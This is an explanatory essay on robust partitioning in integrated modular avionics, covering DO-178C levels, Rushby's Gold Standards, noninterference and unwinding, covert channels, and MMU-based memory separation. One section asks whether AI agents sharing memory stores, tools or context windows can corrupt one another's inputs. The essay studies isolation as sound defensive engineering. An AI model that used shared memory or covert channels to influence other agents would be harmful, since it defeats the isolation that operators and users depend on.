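# Robust partitioning in integrated modular avionics, and whether co-hosted AI agents can be isolated and tested in the same way

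## Why aircraft functions came to share computers

Integrated modular avionics (IMA) is an aircraft architecture in which several functions, such as flight management, cockpit displays and fuel control, share computers, networks and input/output devices. In the older federated architecture, each function has its own computer. Sharing saves weight, power and spare parts. It also lets a fault in one function reach another, so engineers divide the shared computer into partitions, each of which gives one function's software a fixed share of memory, processor time and devices. Partitioning is robust when there is assurance that a fault in one partition cannot harm the behaviour or timing of another.

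### One computer per function

In a federated aircraft, the autopilot, flight management and displays each run on their own computer system. Suppose a programming error makes the flight management computer write to the wrong memory address. That computer may crash, but it can damage only its own memory, so the autopilot keeps running. *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999) pointed out that fault containment is inherent in this arrangement because the functions share so little. They do exchange data, but designers can build each one to detect and tolerate a bad data source.

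This containment is expensive because most functions need several copies of their computer to survive a hardware failure. According to Rushby, there are typically four or more copies for primary flight control and displays, three for the autopilot and automatic landing, two for flight management, and one for the autothrottle. Together, the major functions of a large transport aircraft could use as many as 50 processors. *Europe's Vision of Future Avionics* (Aviation Today, 2006) put the total for a large jet at up to 50 systems and 100 processor boxes, each with its own chassis and power supply.

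All this hardware provides less availability than one might expect, because each spare serves only one function. If an autopilot processor fails on the ground, a working processor in another box cannot replace it, and that fault alone may prevent takeoff.

Rushby argued that the federated design has a safety problem, so cheaper processors and long experience with the design are not enough reason for airlines to keep it. The autothrottle controls engine thrust and the autopilot controls pitch, and a change in either affects the other. Nothing coordinates them in a federated aircraft, so they disturb each other, especially in turbulence. Engineers worked around the problem by adding extra modes, and Rushby traced some of the confusion between pilots and automation to those modes. A shared computer doesn't solve the problem by itself, because someone still has to redesign the control functions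 to work together. The lack of coordination is therefore a weaker reason for IMA than weight and parts.

### The Boeing 777, the Airbus A380 and the Boeing 787

The Boeing 777, introduced in 1995, carried the first IMA system in air transport, according to Aviation Today's *Boeing Integrated Avionics Takes Another Step Forward* (2003). Honeywell's Airplane Information Management System (AIMS) put ten functions, including flight management, primary displays, thrust management and central maintenance, into two cabinets. Sharing also changed how the aircraft handled failures. Boeing wanted a dispatch rate of up to 99.9 per cent for ten days despite any failure. Honeywell met this largely in software, by loading extra copies of applications that could take over from a failed one. The aircraft therefore did not have to carry many different processor modules.

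Airbus spread the A380's shared computing over 30 modules on a common network. The modules came in eight part numbers, which Airbus said was half as many as before. They used the same memory and power supply cards and differed only in their input/output cards, so an airline could stock fewer kinds of spares. Aviation Today's *Integrated Modular Avionics* (2007) reports 22 hosted software functions from about 11 suppliers, including Parker Aerospace for fuel and Hamilton Sundstrand for air conditioning.

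Boeing centralised more on the 787. Its chief systems engineer for the aircraft said in Aviation Today's *Boeing 787* (2005) that the common core system hosts up to 80 functions and eliminated more than 100 line replaceable units (LRUs, the boxes that mechanics remove and swap). GE later counted 80 applications from more than 60 vendors on the core. People usually quote the weight saving, 2,000 pounds (907 kg) less avionics than on earlier comparable aircraft. That figure is the manufacturer's own, published before the 787 had flown, and it does not separate out the weight saved by sharing processors. Boeing (2004) attributed the lighter aircraft partly to remote data concentrators, devices near the sensors that put many signals onto one network, replacing dedicated wiring.

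Neither manufacturer moved every function onto the shared platform, so an aircraft can be partly IMA and partly federated. The A380's flight management software ran on its own computer. On the 787, Honeywell put the flight control electronics in separate cabinets with their own power, which a Honeywell director said was because flight control is so critical.

### New ways for a fault to travel

Rushby described how a faulty function can harm others that share its computer. It can monopolise the processor or the communication system and so deny service to every other function. It can also corrupt another function's memory or send commands to another function's actuators. The other functions can do almost nothing to protect themselves, because their defences run on the same computer that the faulty function has disturbed. The platform, which is the shared hardware and core software on which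 the applications run, therefore has to provide the protection.

Sharing a computer also removes the independence that functions had automatically when they ran in separate boxes. Krodel and Romanski (2007), in *Real-Time Operating Systems and Component Integration Considerations in Integrated Modular Avionics Systems*, gave the example of air traffic control and flight management systems, whose communication capabilities could substitute for each other in an emergency. With separate boxes, the crew still has one system if the other fails, but if both run on one IMA system and it fails, the crew loses both, which is more serious than losing either alone. Partitioning protects each application from errors in its neighbour but not from failure of the computer they share, so the designer has to replicate the platform or place the two functions on different ones.

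*AMC 20-170 Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* (2018), guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), includes both kinds of problem among its certification concerns. It also includes a less obvious one, that separate companies may have developed and verified the hardware and software items independently, leaving nobody with assurance that the whole system behaves as intended once the applications are together on the platform. Throughout, the shared aircraft has to isolate its functions as well as a federated one does.

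### Software levels

The amount of evidence a developer must produce for a piece of airborne software depends on how much harm its failure could do. DO-178C, the guidance document for developing and verifying such software, has five levels. Wind River's *What Is DO-178C?* and Ansys' *What is DO-178C?* agree on the number of objectives, or results the developer must demonstrate, at each level. Both companies sell products to avionics developers. "With independence" means that someone other than the person who produced the item must check it.

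| Level | Failure condition | Possible result | Objectives | With independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Deaths and loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries; crew much less able to operate the aircraft | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | Significantly smaller safety margin or higher crew workload | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | Slightly smaller safety margin; passenger inconvenience | 26 | 2 |
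| E | No effect | No effect on safety or workload | 0 | 0 |

The number of objectives falls most between Levels C and D, from 62 to 26. Software's size and complexity do not affect its level, so a ten-line routine whose failure could bring down the aircraft is Level A. The developers of the 777's avionics worked to the previous edition, DO-178B, which has the same five levels.

### A maintenance application beside a flight display

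Suppose a display application shows the pilots their altitude and attitude, and a maintenance application on the same processor records equipment faults for the mechanics. A wrong reading on the display could be catastrophic, so the display is Level A. If the maintenance application fails, somebody on the ground has to diagnose a fault by hand, so on its own computer it would be Level D. The pairing is realistic, since Honeywell's *Airplane Information Management System (AIMS)* describes the 777 system as hosting both the primary displays and the aircraft's diagnostic and maintenance systems.

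If the two applications share memory and processor time with nothing between them, a bug in the maintenance application could, under some rare combination of faults, make it write a record past the end of its buffer and into the memory where the display keeps the altitude. A bug could also send it into an endless loop that freezes the display. Either way, a Level D program would have caused a catastrophic failure. The display can be shown to be safe only by showing that the maintenance application has no such bug. The evidence for that has to be as strong as the evidence for the display itself, so the maintenance application becomes Level A.

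The number of objectives for the maintenance application rises from 26 to 71, and the number requiring independence rises from 2 to 30. The two applications must meet 142 objectives in total, compared with 97 if they ran on separate computers. The extra work also recurs, because every later change to the fault-recording software is a change to Level A software.

With partitioning, the argument about the display depends on the kernel, the small privileged program that enforces the partitions, and on the hardware the kernel uses, rather than on the quality of the maintenance application. The maintenance application can stay at Level D even with its bug, because the kernel and hardware stop the stray write and the loop uses up only the application's own time.

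Partitioning also adds work, because the whole argument now depends on the kernel, which must itself meet the highest level among the applications it separates. A Level A kernel adds 71 objectives to the 97 above, for a total of 168, compared with 142 without partitioning. This comparison overstates the added work, because a Level A display needs Level A operating software anyway, and the work behind an objective grows with the amount of code it covers. A small kernel that serves twenty applications adds little work per application. Partitioning may well not reduce the total work when it separates only one critical program from one very small minor program.

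Keuning (2000), in *Software partitioning for safety-critical airborne systems in practice*, described one such decision. The Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR was developing a device to manage a helicopter's flight displays, with components at Levels A, B and E. Because the lower-level components were fairly small, the team seriously considered developing everything to Level A, which might have been the better choice on initial effort alone. They chose partitioning because it would let them make later modifications and extensions at the lower level, with less effort. Partitioning added about 1 per cent to the processor load and about 5 per cent to memory use, and the device was certified with it.

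On the 777, the same reasoning applied to more functions. Central maintenance (Level D), flight deck communications (Level C) and the gateway that converts data between the aircraft's buses (Level A) can share processing hardware, yet Honeywell could develop and verify each independently, as Aviation Today reported in 2003.

There is a safety argument as well as an economic one. If every addition to a critical computer requires Level A effort, designers leave out whatever is not essential. Rushby's examples are continuous self-tests and messages that merely inform the pilot, both of which could make the aircraft safer.

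### Standards and roles

Four sets of documents recur in this field:

- ARINC 653 is a standard for the interface between an operating system and the applications that run on it in partitions; Honeywell's operating system for the 777 was its foundation.
- DO-178C is the guidance for developing and verifying airborne software, with the levels described above.
- DO-297, published in 2005, is the guidance for developing an IMA system and getting it certified piece by piece.
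- The FAA and EASA guidance, which both authorities number 20-170, sets out an acceptable way to use DO-297 to show that an IMA system meets the airworthiness rules.

The current American text is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Integrated Modular Avionics Development, Verification, Integration, and Approval Using RTCA/DO-297* (2013). The FAA issued a draft replacement, *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)*, on 4 May 2026 and took comments until 29 May, according to ARSA (2026), a trade association of aircraft repair stations. The draft closely follows the European text, including its list of certification concerns. Applicants to either authority may propose another way to comply.

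DO-297 divides the work among several roles, which Krodel and Romanski (2008) summarised in *Handbook for Real-Time Operating Systems Integration and Component Integration Considerations*. The platform supplier provides the shared hardware and core software. On the Boeing 787, this was Smiths Aerospace, with an operating system from Wind River. An application supplier develops software that performs an aircraft function on that platform, as Rockwell Collins did for the displays and Honeywell for flight management. The system integrator combines the platform with the hosted applications, and Boeing kept overall responsibility for this while working with Smiths. The certification authority, here the FAA, grants approval on behalf of the country of manufacture.

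An application supplier typically doesn't consider the other applications unless its own has to communicate with them. Anyone judging whether the maintenance application can harm the display is therefore judging a combination that neither supplier built. To address this, Krodel and Romanski say that each party must pass on its "commitments", the assumptions and restrictions that the others have to observe for its part to work properly.

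### Agents on shared machinery

AI agents can share resources in a similar way. An agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop so that it can call tools and pursue a task. That software, called the harness, assembles the model's input, stores its memory and executes its tool calls. The context window is the text the model receives as input for one call, and a memory store is a set of saved records that the harness retrieves into later context windows. A tool is a program or service outside the model, such as a file editor, database or email account, which the harness operates when the model's output calls for it. An operator can run agents for many users over one memory store and one set of tools, or let several agents add text to the same context window. A record that one agent saves may then become part of another's input, much as the maintenance application's stray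 write became part of the display's altitude. Can anyone show that agents sharing these resources do not corrupt one another?

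## Stating what isolation must guarantee

Showing that programs on a shared computer are isolated requires a definition of isolation exact enough to check. Rushby proposed two in his 1999 report on partitioning, the Gold Standard and the Alternative Gold Standard. Both work well for partitions that never communicate. Most of the difficulty comes from partitions that have to exchange some data but must not affect each other in any other way.

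### The two Gold Standards

The Gold Standard requires a partitioned computer to provide the same fault containment as an idealised system in which each partition has its own processor and peripherals and every message between partitions travels on a dedicated line. The standard covers only the extra hazard that sharing creates, not failure of the processor itself.

Nobody can test a platform against the Gold Standard, because the idealised system is imaginary. The supplier of a display application, for example, would have to compare its software's behaviour on the shared platform with its behaviour on a dedicated computer that was identical in every other respect. Rushby thought the Gold Standard useful as a mental benchmark for designers and certifiers, but not as a contract with the companies that write the applications.

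The Alternative Gold Standard, which he credited to engineers at Rockwell Collins, requires that software in other partitions not affect the behaviour or performance of the software in a given partition. The supplier can check this on the platform itself, without the imaginary computer, by running the display application with the other partitions empty, running it again with them occupied, and comparing outputs and timing. If the platform meets the standard, the supplier can skip the second run, because results obtained with the other partitions empty, or holding stubs (small programs that stand in for the real sources of data), stay valid when real and possibly faulty applications are installed. Different companies can therefore test and certify their applications separately.

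Such tests can show that a platform fails the Alternative Gold Standard but not that it meets it, because the next maintenance application may do something the last one did not.

The word "unaffected" needs qualifying because some messages between partitions are permitted. When flight management sends the display a new route, for example, the picture changes, as the designers intended. The definition therefore has to allow the effects of intended messages and rule out every other effect, a refinement Rushby left to later work. The original Gold Standard doesn't have this problem, because its idealised system includes the dedicated lines that carry such messages.

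### The official wording

The Gold Standard also helps to identify hazards, because each difference between the shared computer and the idealised one is a way for a fault to spread. The table compares Rushby's two requirements, one against corruption and one against disturbed access to shared resources, with the wording of the official documents. It takes the DO-178C clause from Blasum's quotation in *Partitioning in Safety and Security* and the CAST-2 definitions from Rushby's *Partitioning and Protection*. CAST, the Certification Authorities Software Team, brought together representatives of certification authorities from several continents. Its papers carry less weight than the other documents. *Multi-core Processors* (2016), for instance, includes a notice that it is not official policy or guidance.

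| Source | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Rushby, space partitioning | Software in one partition cannot change another's software or private data, in memory or in transit, or command its private devices or actuators |
| Rushby, time partitioning | Software in one partition cannot affect the service another gets from shared resources, including their performance and the rate, latency, jitter (variation in delay) and duration of scheduled access |
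| DO-178C, section 2.4.1 | A partitioned component must not "contaminate" the code, input/output or data storage of another |
| CAST-2, strict protection | No behaviour of component Y has any effect on the operation of component X |
| CAST-2, safe protection | No behaviour of component Y has any effect on the safety properties of component X |
| DO-297, robust partitioning | Applications on the shared platform are as isolated and independent as they would be in a federated aircraft |

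The DO-178C clause requires roughly the same thing as Rushby's space requirement. Neither prohibits one partition from reading another's data. ARINC 653 also requires, at a minimum, only that the system prevent a partition from writing outside its own memory. Blasum pointed out that prohibiting a partition from contaminating another's data does not imply prohibiting it from reading that data.

One application can also harm another without contaminating its code or data. *Robust Resource Partitioning Approach for ARINC 653 RTOS (2023)* gives the example of memory allocation, in which one process must not be able to request so much memory that another's request fails. Despite its name, Rushby's time requirement covers this case because it applies to the service from any shared resource.

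The difference between strict and safe protection matters more in practice. Suppose a display normally refreshes every 50 milliseconds and is safe as long as it refreshes at least every 100. If activity in the maintenance partition stretches the interval to 52 milliseconds, the display still has safe protection but not strict protection. The Alternative Gold Standard matches strict protection. So does VanderLeest and Wright's (2022) reading of ARINC 653, in which robust partitioning on a single processor core means that one component's execution can have no effect on another.

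Strict protection is harder to build than safe protection, but the argument for it is simpler because a platform supplier can make it without knowing what the display is for. To argue for safe protection, someone has to write down the display's safety properties, check every possible disturbance against them, and repeat both steps whenever the display software changes.

DO-297 returns to the comparison with a federated aircraft, so as a basis for testing it has the same weakness as the original Gold Standard. But it does address how to obtain assurance, which ARINC 653 leaves out. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools for avionics software, quotes a warning in ARINC 653 that compliance with the standard does not assure robust partitioning. An operating system can offer every partitioning function in the standard and still implement one of them badly.

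### Noninterference

Computer security researchers had already found a way to make "unaffected" exact. In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced noninterference, the requirement that what one party observes stays the same when someone removes another party's actions. The check has three steps:

1. Label the inputs. Treat the computer as a machine that starts in a fixed state and receives inputs one at a time, each of which may change the state and returns an output. Label every input with the partition it belongs to, and write a policy that lists which partitions may affect which.
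2. Purge the sequence. Choose the partition to protect, and delete every input that belongs to a partition that may not affect it.
3. Compare the outputs. Run the machine on the full sequence and, from the same starting state, on the purged one. Then give both runs the same further input from the protected partition. The two outputs must match.

Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, wrote the requirement as follows:

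output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α, dom(a))), a)

Here s₀ is the starting state, α is the sequence of inputs, and run(s₀, α) is the state the machine reaches after processing them. The further input is a, and dom(a) is the partition it belongs to. The equation must hold for every α and every a.

In the earlier example of the display and the maintenance application, suppose the policy is that the maintenance partition may not affect the display. The display keeps the altitude in one memory cell. The maintenance partition has room for two fault records, and a bug writes a third record to the altitude cell. The display receives an altitude of 30,000 feet, the maintenance partition records faults 415, 416 and 417, and the display then receives a command to show the altitude. In the full run, it shows 417. The purged sequence contains only the altitude input, so the display shows 30,000.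 The outputs differ, so the system violates the policy.

Purging is the mathematical counterpart of emptying the other partitions. When used as a test, it too checks only the sequences that are run. If the maintenance partition had recorded only two faults, both runs would have shown 30,000 and the test would have missed the bug. The equation covers every sequence of every length, and nobody can run them all.

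Purging also cannot reveal that the display depends on data that was in the maintenance partition's memory from the start, because it deletes only inputs and leaves that data the same in both runs. Von Oheimb's *Information Flow Control Revisited* added a companion requirement, nonleakage, for information already in the state.

### Checking one input at a time

The original definition requires checking outputs after input sequences of any length. Engineers avoid this with an unwinding theorem, which replaces the equation with conditions on single inputs. Noce (2026) gives this as the reason for using one.

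The analyst first decides what each partition's "view" is, meaning the part of the machine's state that looks different to that partition when it changes. In the example, the display's view is the altitude cell. Three conditions must then hold:

- **Output consistency:** if two states look the same to the display, the same display input produces the same output in both.
- **Step consistency:** if two states look the same to the display, they still look the same to it after both receive the same input, whichever partition that input belongs to.
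- **Local respect:** an input from a partition that may not affect the display leaves the display's view unchanged.

The overwriting bug violates local respect. To show this, an analyst can take a state with two fault records and check that one further maintenance input changes the altitude cell. The analyst doesn't have to find the sequence of inputs that leads to that state.

Step consistency catches a different kind of error. Suppose the display corrects each new altitude with a calibration value that it reads from the maintenance partition's memory. Two states with the same altitude but different calibration values can be identical in the display's view, yet the next altitude input will leave different numbers in the cell. Adding the calibration value to the display's view would remove this violation, but any maintenance input that changed the value would then break local respect.

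The three conditions are enough because they keep the display's view the same in the full run and the purged run. Both runs start in the same state, so the views start equal. If the next input comes from a partition that may affect the display, both runs process it, and step consistency keeps the views equal. Otherwise, only the full run processes it, and local respect keeps the views equal. At the end, output consistency makes the outputs match. Rushby also proved a converse, that every system satisfying the equation has some choice of views that meets the three conditions, but finding that choice for a real kernel can still take considerable ingenuity.

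### Policies with permitted channels

In the example, the policy forbade all influence from the maintenance partition. Many systems need a policy that permits influence only by specified routes. The standard example in Rushby's papers is a controller that encrypts messages for a network. A component called Red receives unencrypted messages and sends their bodies through an encryption device, Crypto. It sends their headers through a Bypass, because network switches have to read them. A component called Black reassembles the two and sends them out. Such a policy is called intransitive because Red may affect Crypto and the Bypass, and each of those may affect Black, but Red must not affect Black directly.

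Ordinary purging cannot express this policy. If Red may not affect Black, purging deletes all of Red's actions, so Black must behave as though no message had ever arrived. Allowing Red to affect Black, however, would let Red send plain text directly to Black.

Thomas Haigh and William Young solved the problem in the 1980s by changing which inputs are purged. The purge keeps an input from Red if a permitted intermediary acts after it, and deletes it otherwise. Suppose Red sends one message body, Crypto acts, and Red sends a second body. For Black, the purge keeps Red's first input, because Crypto could have passed its effect on, and deletes the second, because Crypto has not acted since. With longer chains, the purge keeps an input if the later actions include an unbroken series of permitted steps from its sender to the protected component.

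Step consistency must then be weaker. When Crypto acts, it may pass information to Black that Crypto could see and Black could not, so two states that looked the same to Black may legitimately look different afterward. Weak step consistency therefore requires the states to keep looking the same to Black only if they also looked the same to the component whose input is being processed, here Crypto. Output consistency and local respect do not change.

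Researchers needed several attempts to get this right. Goguen and Meseguer's original method for such policies was incorrect, as they recognised. Rushby argued that one of Haigh and Young's unwinding conditions was also wrong, and had a machine check the proof of his replacement. Ron van der Meyden later showed that the definition Rushby used is too weak. Suppose one sender can reach Black only through Crypto 1, and another only through Crypto 2. Both senders act, and then both Cryptos act. The purge keeps all four actions in order, so the definition permits Black's output to depend on which sender acted first. Neither Crypto had information about that order, so it cannot have reached Black through them.

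Van der Meyden proposed a stronger definition, TA-security. According to *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited (2016)*, he proved that Rushby's unwinding method is sound and complete for TA-security, provided that the policy does not change over time. A proof by unwinding therefore rules out the leak about ordering, even though Rushby set out to prove a weaker property.

### Separability

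Rushby's earlier method, separability, is close to a mathematical form of the original Gold Standard. Each partition must appear to have its own processor. The analyst defines one function that maps the real processor's state to that of partition A's imaginary processor, and another that does the same for B. When the real processor executes an instruction for A, A's imaginary processor must change as a dedicated processor would, and B's must not change.

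Input/output devices need conditions of their own, because they can alter the processor's state and interrupt its instructions. Rushby gave four, which for partition A are:

- The effect of A's own devices on A's view depends only on what the devices do and on A's previous view.
- Other partitions' devices cannot change A's view.
- The outputs of A's devices depend only on A's view.
- The next operation that the processor executes for A also depends only on A's view.

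The original form of separability did not allow for permitted messages. Rushby suggested removing the mechanisms that carry them, proving that the remaining components are completely isolated, and treating the removed channels as the only connections. In 1989, Jeremy Jacob pointed out that this proof misses unwanted communication over a permitted channel, because the analyst removes that channel before the proof begins. In the encryption controller, for example, Red could hide parts of the message body in the header fields that go through the Bypass.

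Intransitive noninterference does not close this gap either, because it specifies the route that information takes but not its content. Rushby described specifying what Crypto and the Bypass must do as a separate problem. The avionics equivalent is a faulty application that sends a wrong value in a legitimate message. Partitioning does not prevent this, so the receiving application has to check what it receives.

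### Containing faults and keeping secrets

Rushby concluded in 1999 that partitioning could borrow ideas from these security models but could not simply adopt one of them. Noninterference works well when two partitions, A and B, are completely isolated, because if B's behaviour is independent of everything A does, it is also independent of A's faults.

The purging equation works poorly once A may send B messages. The policy then permits A to affect B, so purging keeps all of A's inputs and the equation no longer restricts what A does to B. It allows A to overwrite B's private data as well as to send a proper message. An intransitive policy can separate the two by treating the message buffer as a third component, C, so that A may affect C and C may affect B, but A may not affect B directly. Rushby found this artificial because the buffer is only a region of memory, yet the model has to treat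 it as a component that takes actions of its own.

Rushby's more basic objection is that noninterference concerns how one run compares with another, so nobody can judge it from a single run. A stray write, by contrast, happens at a definite moment in one run, and an engineer with a complete record of that run could point to it. In formal terms, partitioning is a property, meaning a set of acceptable runs that must contain every run of the system. The standard methods for deriving and verifying an implementation work only for properties, so they do not apply to noninterference. Rushby suspected that partitioning needed something simpler than noninterference.

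That argument is convincing for space partitioning but less so for the Alternative Gold Standard, which also compares runs. You can't tell from a record of one flight that the display would have refreshed two milliseconds sooner with the maintenance partition empty. Somebody has to set a limit, such as 100 milliseconds, to make timing a property of single runs, and the requirement then resembles safe protection more than strict protection.

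Security analysis also assumes that any component may be hostile, whereas partitioning guards only against faulty components and relies on the others to protect themselves. Rushby illustrated the difference with two partitions, A and B, that take turns on a processor and share an area of memory as a scratchpad for temporary values. Each partition begins every turn from a fixed starting point, and the developers have verified that each application works correctly whatever the scratchpad contains at the start of its turn.

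This arrangement is safe against faults, because if A malfunctions and fills the scratchpad with nonsense, B writes its own values over it. B could still read what A left behind, and a security analyst cannot assume that it won't, so the arrangement does not protect against spying. Its safety against faults also depends on the schedule. If the kernel could suspend B in the middle of a calculation to run A, A could overwrite values that B was still using.

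Partitions can also leak information through features that look harmless, without writing to each other's memory. Blasum describes an example in Fiasco.OC, a small operating system kernel that permits at most 2,047 mappings of any page of memory. One partition sends a 1 by using up all the mappings of a shared read-only page, or a 0 by leaving some free. Another partition then tries to map the page and reads a 1 if the attempt fails or a 0 if it succeeds.

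Such a signal requires a cooperating sender and receiver, so a fault is unlikely to produce it. The mechanism still matters for partitioning, as Rushby argued about a similar channel that uses file names. A faulty application that accidentally used up the mappings would make its neighbour's request fail. Security methods for finding hidden channels can therefore help avionics engineers even if they have no secrets to protect.

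The remedies carry over less well. A hidden channel may work through timing, for instance when one program loads a shared bus and another measures the delay. Security designers often make such a channel harmless by adding randomness until it carries fewer than about 10 bits per second. For an aircraft, the added randomness is worse than the channel because it makes every application's timing less predictable.

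### Unpredictable systems and combined systems

The noninterference equation assumes that the same inputs always produce the same outputs. When several processors run at their own pace, events can occur in a different order each time, so two runs with identical inputs may diverge. For these nondeterministic systems, researchers compare the set of behaviours possible when the other party's inputs are present with the set possible when they are removed.

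A tester who compares only such sets of possible outcomes can miss a flow of information. Rushby gives the example of two parties, High and Low, where High must not affect Low. If High has received no input, Low outputs an odd or an even number unpredictably. If High has received a number, Low outputs an odd number when High's latest number was odd and an even number when it was even. The set of possible outputs is the same in both situations, so the system passes most definitions of noninterference, even though High's latest number determines whether Low's output is odd or even in the second.

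The flow appears when someone connects the system to another component that sends High only even numbers. Low then outputs only even numbers whenever High is active. Daryl McCullough had shown in 1987 that, more generally, two systems can each satisfy a noninterference policy and together form a system that violates it. This is a problem for a system integrator, who wants to combine components that other companies have already verified. Researchers proposed many alternative definitions that still hold when systems are combined, but Rushby judged that these either had no natural meaning as a security requirement or were too restrictive for practical systems.

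Bill Roscoe attributed the problem to nondeterminism itself and required that each component appear deterministic from each security level. The example with odd and even numbers fails this requirement because Low's output is unpredictable to Low. Rushby called Roscoe's requirement a partial resolution.

Implementing a specification can reintroduce the same problem. If a specification permits either an odd or an even output, an implementation can satisfy it by copying High's latest number. Engineers also normally accept an implementation that does more than the specification requires. By that rule, a manufacturer could build the encryption controller with its four specified channels, add a fifth that runs directly from Red to Black, and still count the product as correct. Whoever checks an isolated system against its specification therefore has to show that every required function works and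 that the added detail has no effect on behaviour at the specified interfaces.

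## Separating memory, devices and messages

To separate partitions in space, a platform has to stop a program from writing where it should not, whatever instructions the program contains. Most platforms do this with a memory management unit (MMU), a circuit that checks every address a program uses against a table. The kernel gives the MMU a different table for each partition. However, some devices can write to memory without going through the MMU. Applications also need a permitted way to exchange data.

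### Confining a partition

The processor has at least two modes, including user mode for applications and supervisor mode for the kernel. Krodel (2004), in *Commercial Off-The-Shelf Real-Time Operating System and Architectural Considerations*, a research report for the FAA, describes this arrangement on the PowerPC. A status register holds the current mode, and only supervisor-mode code can change it. If an application tries to halt the processor or change the MMU's settings, the instruction normally causes a trap, which is a forced jump into the kernel.

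Each entry in an MMU table maps a block of addresses to physical memory and sets whether the partition may read, write or execute the contents. The kernel keeps the tables of different partitions separate except where the designers want two partitions to communicate, and no table lets an application write to the kernel's memory. An entry can make code execute-only, so a partition cannot overwrite its own program. However, tasks within the same partition are not protected from each other.

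When one partition's turn on the processor ends, the kernel has to deal with everything in the processor's registers. Rushby described two ways to do it:

- **Restoration:** the kernel saves all the registers in memory reserved for the outgoing partition, then loads the values it saved earlier for the incoming one. These include the MMU registers. The incoming partition continues from the instruction where it stopped.
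- **Restart:** each partition begins every turn afresh, as in the earlier scratchpad example. The kernel must still reset the MMU registers and the program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction. It can leave old values in the other registers, like those in the scratchpad, if the application tolerates them.

Either way, engineers need a complete list of the registers, and minor ones are easy to miss. If the maintenance application changes how the processor rounds decimal numbers and the kernel does not restore that setting, the display may calculate a slightly different altitude, even though no other application has written to its memory. Rushby warned that errors and omissions in processor documentation make such a list hard to complete.

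Old software moved into a partition can fail because of a privileged instruction in a branch that it rarely takes. A program written for a dedicated computer probably runs in supervisor mode, which allows such instructions, but in a partition they cause a trap. Because testing may never reach the branch, Krodel recommended searching the machine code for privileged instructions.

### From an illegal write to a response

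Rushby cited the loss of the Phobos I spacecraft, in which a keyboard buffer overflowed into the memory of a critical flight control function. The maintenance application in the earlier example has the same kind of bug, because its third fault record overwrites the display's altitude. Suppose an MMU now separates the two applications, and the first two records fill the end of the last memory block the maintenance partition may write to.

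1. The maintenance application, in user mode, executes an instruction to store data just past its second record.
2. The MMU finds no entry that allows this partition to write there. The write does not take place, so the altitude stays correct.
3. The processor saves the address of the instruction and other details of its state, switches to supervisor mode and jumps to the kernel's routine for memory violations.
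4. The kernel identifies the error and the partition that was running, and passes them to the health monitor, the part of the platform's software that ARINC 653 makes responsible for handling faults.
5. The health monitor looks up the error in a table that the system integrator has filled in, and carries out the response given there.

The system can respond to the error at three levels. At process level, a routine inside the application handles the error, perhaps by discarding the record and continuing. (A process is one of the tasks within a partition.) At partition level, the platform can act on the whole application, for instance by restarting it. At module level, the response affects the entire computer. A module-level response would be a poor choice for this error, because resetting the computer would blank the display over a maintenance fault, but it may be the only choice for an error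 in the kernel.

On PikeOS, a commercial operating system for partitioned computers, the integrator sets the level and action for each error in each partition state, according to PTC's *Partition HM table (ARINC for PikeOS code)*. A memory violation during start-up can therefore have a different response from the same violation in flight. The 2016 patent *Optimal multi-core health monitor architecture* describes one fault log for the computer and one for each partition. Krodel added that a response at process or partition level uses the offending partition's own processor time, so the display loses none. The health monitor's code must be verified to the same level as the operating system.

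The MMU catches only writes outside the permitted memory. If the maintenance application's third record had overwritten other data in its own partition, the MMU would not have caught it. A program keeps temporary data in an area called the stack, and designers can catch some of these errors by placing a forbidden page, a small block of addresses, at the end of it. A stack that grows into this page causes a trap, but a function with a very large array may write beyond the page without touching it.

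Krodel followed one avionics developer as it planned and ran stress tests on a partitioned operating system. The tests found no anomalies, but while preparing them the developer discovered an obscure way for a stack to overflow and changed the memory design so that the overflow would cause a trap.

### A full operating system or a small kernel

A platform can run a full operating system in supervisor mode beneath all the partitions, but partitioning then depends on a lot of code, including services that have nothing to do with separation. The alternative is to run only a small kernel in supervisor mode and give each partition its own copy of the other services. Then neither a bug in the maintenance application nor one in its partition's services can damage the display.

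ARINC 653 distinguishes a module operating system, which manages partitions, from a partition operating system, which manages the processes inside one. It does not specify which processor mode each should run in. If the partition operating system runs in user mode, the application can call it like any other function, without switching modes or checking parameters. But clock ticks and device signals arrive in the kernel, so the supplier has to build a mechanism to pass them to the partition. Some suppliers avoid this by running both operating systems in supervisor mode, which requires a mode switch on every application call.

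One advantage of a small kernel is that less code needs the strongest evidence. According to Krodel, the US National Security Agency limited the code that enforces isolation to 4,000 lines when it analysed kernels mathematically for the highest level of security certification. A full operating system would exceed that limit. Speed was once an objection to small kernels. Rushby noted that early ones such as Mach performed disappointingly, but a second generation was performing well by 1999.

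### Fixed or changing memory tables

An MMU keeps the entries it is using in a small, fast store called a translation lookaside buffer (TLB). On some processors the kernel fills the TLB itself. A general-purpose operating system on such a processor keeps a larger table in ordinary memory. When a program uses an address whose entry is missing from the TLB, an interrupt runs kernel code that copies the entry from the table into the TLB, replacing an older one.

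Cheptsov and Khoroshilov, in *Robust Resource Partitioning Approach for ARINC 653 RTOS*, argued against doing this on an aircraft. Almost any memory access might set off the interrupt, so the worst-case running time has to include it. The code that changes the protection also runs throughout the flight, which makes it harder to verify. They proposed working out every entry on a development computer and loading a partition's complete set each time its turn begins, so that the kernel makes no decisions about memory during flight.

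On an avionics computer with a 1.2 GHz PowerPC processor, loading 64 entries took at most 3,520 nanoseconds, while a single interrupt took at least 618 nanoseconds. Loading all 64 entries therefore takes about as long as six interrupts, and no memory access during the partition's turn then has to wait for an interrupt. The researchers took these measurements on their own operating system.

This approach is less flexible, because the memory of the kernel and one partition must fit into the available entries. The smallest processor Cheptsov and Khoroshilov considered has 16 entries. Code and data for the kernel and the partition take at least four, which leaves at most 12 for stacks, devices and everything else. Cheptsov and Khoroshilov said this had been enough in real projects, but acknowledged that some memory layouts become impossible.

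Many newer processors fill the TLB automatically, and software cannot load it directly. One suggested approach for these processors is to have the kernel read one address from each of a partition's pages at the start of the partition's turn, so that the hardware fetches the entries in advance. This gives predictable timing only if all the entries fit in the TLB at once.

### Checking addresses in software

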